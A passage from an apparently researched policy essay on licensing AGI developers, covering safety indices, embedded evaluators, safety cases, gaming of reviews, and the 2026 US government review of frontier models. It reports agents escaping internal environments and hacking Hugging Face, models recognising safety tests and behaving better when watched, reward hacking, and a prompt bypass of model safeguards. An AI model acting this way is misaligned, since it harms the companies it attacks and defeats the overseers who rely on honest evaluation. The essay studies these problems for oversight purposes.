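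Research funders can follow the careers of people they turned down, but an AGI authority could learn nothing more from the projects it had closed. A winning project with a 10% risk of catastrophe would still avoid it 90% of the time, compared with 97.5% for one with a 2.5% risk, so a good outcome would be only weak evidence that the authority had chosen well. Researchers needed data from tens of thousands of grants to learn how weakly panel scores predict results. An AGI authority would have to test its reviewers before the decision, perhaps by giving them models with deliberately hidden faults and counting how many they found.

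## Rating AI developers on safety: what reviewers see and what developers can game

Outside groups already rank AI developers on safety, although no government uses the results to grant licences. The best-known ranking is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition came out in July. Its reviewers work mostly from public documents. Since October, small teams of outside evaluators have also been working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, where they can see much more but can't publish all of it.

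### The AI Safety Index

The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and whether it protects whistleblowers. They also sent each company 35 questions, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Seven experts in machine learning and AI governance then graded the companies from A+ to F, with each expert grading the subjects they knew.

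The indicators fall into six domains that count equally towards the overall score, so the four indicators on existential safety, meaning preparation for AI that could escape human control, together count as much as the ten on information sharing. The safety frameworks domain covers companies' published rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall |
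|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | F (0.47) |
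| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | F (0.33) |

The experts graded against absolute standards, so an authority could use grades like these for either kind of review. If it licensed only the top company, it would choose Anthropic, but if it required at least a B- (a score of 2.7), it would license none.

Since the December 2025 edition, Meta has risen from sixth to fourth, xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh, and OpenAI's grade has slipped from C+ to C. It is hard to tell how much of xAI's fall reflects worse safety. The company answered the questions for the previous edition but not for this one. The institute also added two indicators on current harms, covering major incidents and military use. The experts failed xAI on current harms after reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images, including images of minors.

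The five companies that answered the questions took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also helps directly, because it is one of the indicators and lets a company describe practices it hasn't published. Z.ai answered and finished 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which didn't.

The Future of Life Institute also campaigns, and another of its indicators is whether a company endorsed the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence for now, which the institute lists among its own projects. An advocacy group can reasonably ask this, but a licensing authority couldn't fairly give marks for supporting its own policies.

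### How far the order depends on weights

Anthropic leads in five of the six domains, so it would come first under most weightings. OpenAI leads in the sixth, risk assessment. If the other five domains were weighted equally, OpenAI would come first only if risk assessment counted for more than half of the total.

However, an AGI licence would mainly be about catastrophes, and the most relevant domains are risk assessment and existential safety. Anthropic and OpenAI have the same published letter grades in both, so those grades alone would not show which company had won. Anthropic's visible lead comes from the other four domains, above all governance. Governance arguably matters a great deal, because it affects what a company does when safety and profit conflict, but the authority would then be choosing the winner largely based on its view of governance.

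The lower rankings change more easily with the weight given to each domain. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both beat Meta on current harms, and would overtake it overall if that domain counted for half of the total. If only risk assessment and safety frameworks counted, xAI would be fifth instead of seventh.

Within each domain, the experts chose their own weights. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how well the experts agreed, which researchers have done for grant reviewers. All seven experts relied on evidence collected by the same staff, so they could all have made the same mistakes.

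A newer rating tests models instead of company practices. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that leading models differ greatly in how safely they behave as autonomous agents, and that models with openly available weights did worst. A company can't improve such a result by publishing a better policy. But such tests are weak evidence of whether the company would notice a fault in its next model, or stop if it found one. The two kinds of evidence can also conflict. Alibaba Cloud did better on safety benchmarks than the institute's experts expected, but failed in risk assessment, where it gave them little material to review.

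### What outsiders cannot see

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are true. It often can't tell whether a company's safety practices are poor or the company just says little about them. Companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting their model weights from theft, so the institute doesn't grade it, although this spending would be one of the most important facts about an AGI project.

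Outsiders know even less about models that companies use internally before release. OpenAI was the only company to explain how outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it said the testing finished only after staff had used the model widely for some time.

The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. In July, agents running inside OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) write in *AISN #79* that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic, the two highest-ranked developers, had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. The ranking could still be right, since other developers may have had similar incidents without noticing or reporting them. A reviewer that lowered a developer's score for every reported incident would give developers a reason to look less hard for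 incidents.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. For example, a monitoring system is of little use if it does not cover all of the company's agents.

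Developers also choose which results to publish. In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which Anthropic had shown to METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. In the private version, the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it sounded more certain than the company's own analysis.

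The difference mattered because a speed-up could be an early warning of danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Evaluators inside the companies

METR has come closest to comparing developers from the inside. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR spent a month assessing the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. All four companies took part in the same exercise over the same period, which a comparative review would also require.

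Access has since become deeper but less uniform. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to that of its own employees. The team's six members use company equipment and can work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, though it can require them to remove some sensitive information.

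METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted evidence. Disclosing the redactions is much better than silence because readers know what kind of evidence is missing, but they still have to take METR's word for what it showed.

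OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. Each works on an agreed set of questions and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project in which six people will spend four months at the company. They will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, during training, in tests and in internal use. Apollo may also explain publicly what restrictions it worked under. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which staff will check how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (finding a way to score well without doing the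 task properly).

Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise but praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to run it.

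METR now works inside both companies, so it may be better placed than anyone else to compare them. But it sees more at Anthropic, and could easily find more faults there for that reason alone. An authority that only counted faults would favour the developer that let inspectors see less. To avoid this, the authority would have to give inspectors the same access at every developer, or trust a score less when inspectors had seen little, as in the correction for uncertain scores described earlier.

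These arrangements also depend on the developers' goodwill. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and negotiated the terms. A licensing authority would need the power to send its own reviewers and have them read everything, though it could still keep commercial secrets out of its published reasons.

### Safety cases as submissions

A developer applying for a licence would also have to explain why its evidence shows that its project is safe. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said that it had introduced such explanations, called safety cases, for its own use, and that a model must pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. An authority could ask every applicant for the same documents. Because OpenAI needs its safety cases to make its own decisions, they may be franker than a public report, at least until the company knows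 that a licence depends on them.

Anthropic's risk reports are similar, and METR has already reviewed several of them. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied an unredacted report on its Claude Opus 4.6 model and other material. METR thought the report generally represented its evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places. It reviewed a February version and then a revised one from March. This back-and-forth is useful when a developer is trying to understand its own risks, but in a contest an applicant could also use it to learn how to write a more convincing case for the same system.

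Comparing two good safety cases would be harder than reviewing one. Suppose developer A argues that its model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, and reviewers put the chance that this is wrong at 3%. Developer B accepts that its model might be capable but relies on two safeguards, each with a 10% chance of failing. If the safeguards fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1%, and B is safer. If they always fail together, the chance is 10%, and A is safer. In general the chance is

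0.01 + 0.09r,

where r is the correlation between the two failures. A is safer if r is above about 0.22. Nobody is likely to know r that precisely for safeguards that have rarely faced a determined attack.

### Why effort moves to what is scored

Developers would also adapt their safety work to the review. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied this kind of problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their best-known example, a teacher paid according to pupils' test results may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking because the tests don't measure them.

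A simple version of their model can represent an AI developer. Let x be its effort on safety work that reviewers score, such as running standard tests, and y its effort on work that they can't score, such as searching for dangers nobody has described yet. Each unit of either is worth 1 to the developer, which doesn't want an accident. The review adds a reward of R for each unit of scored work. The total cost is

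½x² + ½y² + kxy,

where k, between 0 and 1, measures how much the two kinds of work compete for the same staff and computing power. The developer does best by choosing

x = (1 + R − k)/(1 − k²) and y = (1 − k(1 + R))/(1 − k²),

as long as y is not negative. A larger reward therefore increases scored work and reduces the rest. The table shows the results when k is 0.5. In the last two columns, safety is a weighted average of x and y.

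| Reward R | Scored work | Unscored work | Safety if both count equally | Safety if unscored work counts four times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

In the last column, the developer's scored work triples while its real safety falls by 40%. The reward improves safety only if a unit of scored work does more than k times as much good as a unit of unscored work. Incomplete scoring can still be useful, but the authority has to know roughly how much the scoring leaves out.

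Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when an important task can't be measured, weak rewards for the measurable tasks may be best. Public contracts or earlier access to chips would distort safety work less than a sole licence to build AGI, which would be about the strongest reward available. They also considered giving measured and unmeasured tasks to different people. An authority could require each developer to maintain a research team that has no part in preparing its application, though it would be hard to stop managers from moving the best researchers to the team that does prepare it.

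The Index gives developers some easy ways to improve their scores. On its website, the Future of Life Institute suggests how each company could do better next time "with relatively modest effort", for example by publishing a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy. Most of these suggestions are sensible, but the experts found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had treated whistleblowers or dissenting staff in ways that didn't match their policies. Companies without a safety framework could also get some credit for signing general commitments.

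A developer can also train its model to pass known tests. If reviewers always ask for dangerous instructions in a few standard ways, the developer can teach the model to refuse those requests without checking whether it would answer unusual ones. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, because engineers normally keep the changes that improve test results. After many rounds, the model may do much better on the tests than in real use.

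Selective reporting is even easier. Like drug companies, developers run most of their own tests, and they could submit only the most flattering results. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that leading labs are disclosing less and that independent tests don't always confirm what developers report.

Finally, a developer can win a licence with a promise and drop it later, as some broadcasters did. AI companies have weakened promises even without a licence at stake. According to the Index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a voluntary system eroding before governments have replaced it. Some companies say their pledges now depend on what competitors do. An authority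 should therefore give little credit for a promise unless it becomes a condition of the licence.

### Models that recognise tests

In early December 2026, OpenAI said that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to a news summary on AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* page. Apollo Research and OpenAI had already shown that models behave differently when they know they are being evaluated or overseen. They also found that models can increasingly favour what a grader wants over what users ask for as one kind of training progresses.

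Models that behave better when they recognise a test distort safety rankings more if some recognise tests more often than others. Suppose developer A's model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks and developer B's in 2%, but neither does so when it recognises a test. If A's model recognises 80% of the tests and B's recognises 20%, reviewers will see misbehaviour in 1% of A's tests and 1.6% of B's. They will rank A as safer, although its model is two and a half times as likely to misbehave in real use.

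Reviewers could correct for this by dividing each result by the share of tests that the model did not recognise, but they would have to estimate that share. If they thought A's model recognised only 40% of the tests, they would put its real rate of misbehaviour at 1.7% and still prefer A's model to B's. A model sometimes writes in its reasoning that it suspects a test. Counting those cases gives reviewers only a minimum for the share it recognised, because it may also suspect a test without writing so.

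More capable models are probably better at recognising tests. If so, safety reviews would tend to err in favour of the most capable applicant, whose hidden faults could do the most damage. A developer could unintentionally make this worse, since training a model on many artificial scenarios may teach it to recognise them.

The best remedy is probably to examine what models do in ordinary work, where there is no test to recognise. Developers use their own models heavily, and reviewers could take a random sample of the records of that use. This is another reason to want evaluators inside the companies. The sample still wouldn't reveal how a model would behave in a rare emergency, or with powers it has never had.

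### Secret tests, audits and penalties

Developers can't train towards tests they have never seen. The authority could write its own tests and run them on its own computers, because a developer that hosts the model can read the questions as they arrive. It would have to retire any test that leaked. A model can still recognise a secret test as a test, and a losing applicant could complain that it had no way to check the test that closed its project. The authority could publish the tests after its decision, but it would then have to write new ones for the next round, which would make it harder to compare results between years. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports.

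With only a few applicants, the authority could inspect every developer and read a random sample of each one's records. If a developer has concealed problems in 2% of its test records, inspectors who check 100 of them at random have an 87% chance of finding at least one problem record. This works only if the developer can't first remove whole experiments from the list of records, so inspectors should compare that list with the computing logs.

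Penalties for false statements would have to be very large. Suppose a lie would increase the expected value of a developer's application by G. If inspectors catch it with probability q, the developer gains nothing and pays a fine of F. The fine deters a developer that cares only about money if

F > G × (1 − q)/q.

If a sole licence is worth $100 billion and an undetected lie raises the chance of winning it by 20 percentage points, the expected gain from that lie, G, is $20 billion. To deter lying, the fine must exceed $180 billion if inspectors catch one lie in ten, but only about $2.2 billion if they catch nine in ten. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk but caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation. A penalty of that size may be enough to embarrass a company, but not to deter one competing for a sole AGI licence.

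If the authority discovers the lie before it decides, it can disqualify the applicant and choose another. Several years later, the other projects may have closed, so withdrawing the licence would leave the country with no project, and the winner would know this. Fining or banning the executives who signed the application would be easier, since neither would stop the project.

Whistleblowers can report problems that inspectors would not know to look for, such as an instruction to leave out an experiment. Their protection is still patchy. The Future of Life Institute found that only two of the nine companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published whistleblowing policies, and that even the leading policies had hardly any standards for investigating complaints. An exclusive licence would make reporting more costly, because many employees own shares that would be worth far more if their company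 won. The authority could pay whistleblowers a share of any fine and let them report to it directly before the decision.

Independent auditors might also catch some of these problems. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. But an auditor has some reason not to displease a company that hired it and can replace it. For a licence, the authority should choose the auditors and could charge all applicants equally to cover the cost.

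### Rivals as critics

A developer's competitors can probably judge its safety claims better than most officials can. If they were competing for a single licence, they would also have a strong reason to expose problems with those claims. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) showed that a decision-maker can learn the truth from self-interested parties if their interests conflict enough and they can't fabricate evidence.

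In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models for dangerous tendencies and published the results. The tests were voluntary, and no licence was at stake. If the companies were competing for a licence, they would probably try harder to find faults, but they would also have more reason to exaggerate minor ones and overwhelm the licensing authority with complaints.

A larger problem is that rivals could attack a public model but would know little about an unreleased one or about another company's security. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence specifically to keep useful information from other developers, and any authority would have to respect similar concerns. Letting rivals read full safety cases could improve the review, but it could also spread methods for building more capable systems and so speed up the race that the licence was meant to end.

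An authority could get some of the benefit without sharing secrets by inviting each developer to propose tests, then running every test on all the applicants' models in its own facilities. A developer would gain nothing by proposing a test that its own model failed, and inspectors could reject tests that measured only trivial differences. Rivals would still have no reason to mention weaknesses they all shared, so the authority would have to look for those itself, with help from researchers who don't expect to win the licence.

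## The United States government's review of frontier models in 2026

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two best models three days after their release, which the groups that grade AI developers on safety have no power to do. Two weeks later it persuaded OpenAI to limit the launch of a similar model. Officials judged each model separately and didn't rank the developers, so this wasn't a comparative review. But they treated two close rivals differently without publishing any criteria, and they faced most of the objections that the losers of an AGI contest would raise.

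### Executive Order 14409

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and officials wanted to examine such models before other people could use them. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that arguments inside the administration about how strict the review programme should be had delayed the order for weeks.

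*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order printed in the Federal Register, gave three departments 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The departments also had to design a voluntary framework that lets developers ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that will get it early.

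Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, so the public could wait longer than 30 days. News reports often describe them instead as the period before public release.

The classified threshold measures how capable a model is at hacking, not how strong its safeguards are. The order sets no standard for those safeguards and does not specify what happens if officials find them inadequate. It also focuses on release, so even a strict review would probably not have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face.

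The order explicitly does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". When Trump signed it, Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in his White House, argued that the order would work as a licensing system anyway. The government took its first big step toward such a system ten days after the signing.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity work.

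At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. It complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known use of export controls of this kind.

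The reasons for the controls came out gradually. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and that their report reached the government. With the right prompt, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code to exploit one of them. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* gives a different explanation from an official, who said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps in a few weeks. Fortune (2026) reports that when the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had been working to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

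A developer would have to respond to each of these reasons differently. It can fix a weak safeguard, but it can do little about the state of the government's own computers except wait, and "alignment" with American interests could mean almost anything.

Anthropic then tested other models on the tasks from the Amazon technique. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including its own small and fairly old Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit. If these results are right, the government took one model off the market for something competing models could also do.

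This is a good argument for a limited kind of comparison. If officials had run the same test on every leading model, they would have known before acting whether Fable 5 was unusual. But the results don't fully answer the security concern, because a bypass matters more when the model behind the safeguards is exceptionally good at hacking. A slightly better bypass might release abilities that Haiku 4.5 doesn't have. Anthropic replied that nobody had found a "universal" bypass that unlocked a wide range of these abilities. The company had a strong interest in this conclusion, but the government has not published evidence against it.

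Anthropic trained an additional filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused harmless programming requests more often. The company reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing group, examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

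The company also promised to give officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with government testers, and supply computing power for their research. Some of these commitments continued older arrangements. They should all help officials learn what the developer knows, but a regulator that runs its tests on a company's computers is in a weaker position to shut down that company's project.

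### OpenAI's limited launch

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was offline. Two White House offices asked it to release the model first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios reported that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the offices made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability, and that officials wanted to be sure any company with such a model had adequate safeguards.

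The limited launch began on 26 June. OpenAI sent the government the names of proposed customers and received feedback on them (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). The company said that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, had not reached the critical level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety policy. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the model found the beginnings of an attack but didn't produce a working one. OpenAI complied with the request but objected to such a process becoming the "long-term default". It released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

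| | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government stepped in | Three days after release | Before release |
| Method | A binding export-control directive | A request |
| Main reason reported | A way round the safeguards | Capability similar to Mythos |
| Who could use the model meanwhile | Nobody outside the company | A small group of partners known to the government |
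| Time until the public had access | 19 days after the directive | 13 days after the limited launch |

The government published no criteria to explain why it made a request about GPT-5.6 but issued an order about Fable 5. This may be because OpenAI hadn't launched yet, so a request was enough, whereas Anthropic had already released its models and had reportedly refused to pause. If so, OpenAI got gentler treatment for being more cooperative, not for being safer. The government was also in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military contracts, and Transformer wrote that it was hard to tell whether safety was the real motive.

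Neither company had to stop training. The government delayed two products by less than three weeks each and left the number of frontier projects unchanged. In the earlier worked example, however, most of the reduction in risk comes from closing projects.

### The August framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, and it met with technology companies the next day to discuss it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order requires the hacking tests, but not the framework, to be classified, so many observers expected to read the framework, but officials have shown it only to selected companies.

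According to leaked details in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), government testers would keep the models in high-security environments, limit the number of employees with access and log who used them. Officials from various parts of the administration would conduct the review, with no single office in charge. This could bring in more expertise, but a developer might satisfy one department and then hear a new objection from another. Before GPT-5.6 came out, Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

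The review also leaves out open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). This may be realistic, since no order can recall open models once they are released. But a developer could then avoid the review by releasing its model in the form that is hardest to control.

Participation is still legally voluntary. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, calls the arrangement a system of "soft compliance" in which a company can't really refuse once the White House sees a security risk, according to an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*). The treatment of Anthropic in June presumably made this clear to the other developers.

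The secrecy led to a lawsuit against federal agencies, which Hale (2026) reported on 3 September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October. Conner (2026) listed basic matters that were still unclear at that point in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

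### Who counts as a trusted partner

The government didn't rank developers, but it began to choose which of their customers would be trusted partners, who get powerful models before the public does. The purpose of early access is mainly defensive. Banks and hospital systems can use a model to find and repair flaws in their software before criminals have the same tool, and software companies can repair products that millions of people use.

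Developers picked these partners themselves at first. In June, about 200 firms, including Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft, had access to Mythos through Anthropic's invitation-only programme, according to Fortune (2026). After the export controls, Anthropic needed government approval to restore access for even some of these firms. The White House has since gone further with a programme called Gold Eagle. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* argues that if developers can't release their best models until officials approve the partner list, the government has taken control of the models' distribution without legislation. A White House official denied that the administration approves companies' releases and said testing is voluntary, according to Webull's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful*.

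Nobody has published the rules for joining the whitelist. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership as one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America. A firm with early access can secure its systems and build new products while its competitors wait. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that officials have also not made clear whether allied governments qualify.

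If only a few organisations can safely have a model at first, officials have to select among them. They could openly choose partners based on how much damage an attack on them would do and how well they protect the models they receive. A regional power company might then come before a large software firm that mainly wants to improve its products. Without such a rule, a rejected firm can't tell whether it lost because of poor security, a shortage of places or its politics.

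An exclusive AGI licence would make this choice much more important. If one project alone could build the most capable systems, only those on its partner list could use them, and a company left off the list couldn't turn to another developer.

### Whether secrecy favours incumbents

In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports their argument that secrecy entrenches the largest developers, because officials had previewed the framework with selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source ones. However, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists a variety of smaller companies among those at the August meeting, so they were not entirely excluded.

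The argument is plausible because a developer that knows the rules can schedule government testing alongside its own, prepare the right security measures and tell customers when to expect the model. A developer that doesn't know whether its model is covered may finish it and then face weeks of unexpected delay. The three developers that commented on the draft could also object to requirements they found difficult, while nobody asked most of their competitors for comments.

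In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, Ball points out that a developer earns back much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts four months, Fable 5 was offline for about a sixth of it (19 days). A large company can absorb the lost revenue more easily than a new one.

For now, the damage to small developers is probably limited. The review covers only models with advanced hacking abilities, which few small companies can build, and the open-source developers who missed the meeting are exempt. The damage would grow as more companies built models with these abilities, or if officials extended the review to open models.

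The administration has reasonable grounds for keeping part of the process secret. Developers could train a model to score just below a published threshold, and publishing the test questions might help attackers. But neither concern applies to rules about who decides, how long they have, what evidence a developer must submit and how it can challenge the result. An official told Axios that even unclassified material doesn't have to go to everyone, which is true but a weak reason to withhold these rules. The government could publish the procedure and keep the tests classified.

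### The dispute over informal licensing

Ball wrote in late June that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. He expected officials to answer "no" to every developer until they had a safety standard, and he doubted they could write a good one soon. He knew of nobody in the administration with experience at a frontier AI company. Officials had dismissed a new head of CAISI within days of hiring him, and its staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the period.

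The prediction was too pessimistic. The government cleared Fable 5 within days and GPT-5.6 within two weeks, and CAISI's researchers were evidently working again by the end of June. But the next developer couldn't learn from either approval what it would have to do, because officials mostly didn't explain their decisions. A series of individual decisions can become a usable standard if officials explain them, as courts do in their judgments.

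Ball also argues that developers need real users to improve their safeguards. Engineers can't anticipate every way people will try to misuse a model, or every legitimate request that a filter will wrongly block. This is a good reason for staged releases, but a weaker one for immediate general release if the first serious misuse could do enormous damage. Ball disclosed that he was about to join OpenAI, so his position is not entirely disinterested.

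Adam Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) that the president now in effect decides which standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them, although Congress has not given him that authority. Conner thinks officials could use this power to help a favoured company or political party.

Transformer called the system "arbitrary" because it had no formal tests or agreed thresholds, and objected that it took effect only after customers had begun to rely on Fable 5. The government had also used export law for a purpose the law was not designed for.

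All these critics accept that the danger is real. Ball considers the administration's security concerns legitimate and raised them himself when he worked there. Conner concedes that the action over Mythos may have been justified and that another administration might have done the same. Transformer says that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a clear and fair legal process. Since then, the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents have strengthened the case for some kind of control.

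The administration could therefore fairly defend what it did in June as an emergency measure, because it faced a new and serious capability, had no suitable law, and allowed both models back within three weeks. This defence is less convincing for a framework that officials had two months to write and have kept secret for at least two more. An AGI authority would have even less excuse for improvising, because it would plan its contest in advance and the losing projects might never reopen.

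### Proposals for a statute

Conner wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model. The government would have to disclose its actions, companies could go to court, and Congress might be able to overrule the decision. He describes two bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with some of these issues. The FRONTIER Act began in the House with bipartisan support.

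Ball would regulate the developer instead of each model. Government-licensed private auditors would check whether a company follows its own safety policy and how it supervises AI systems that help build their successors. Certification could be compulsory, or the government could reward it with protection from some lawsuits or access to public contracts. Ball considers the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, very close to his proposal. The White House's December deadline for hiring outside auditors already puts part of the idea into practice.

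This would be a threshold review, but each developer would write its own threshold. A company with a lax policy could pass by following it. Ball acknowledges this problem and hopes that auditors who work in several companies will gradually agree on good practice. Those auditors would also be well placed to notice which company's policy was strictest, but the plan doesn't include ranking the companies.

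Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web reported that month that the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, and Anthropic has said it will revise that wording.

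Under the court requirement, officials would have needed written evidence before Fable 5 went offline in June, and a bypass that exposed flaws other models could also find would probably not have been enough. But a judge might take weeks to understand a real emergency. The standard would also almost entirely rule out an exclusive licence, because a project that comes second in a safety ranking may be nearly as safe as the winner, and the government could hardly show that the runner-up was about to cause a catastrophe.

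Ball's certificates and Anthropic's court test both involve judging each developer or model on its own. Congress would have to write quite different legislation to authorise a contest between them. It will soon have to start again in any case, because bills that have not passed by 3 January 2027 lapse when the new Congress begins.

### Legal limits on excluding a qualified rival
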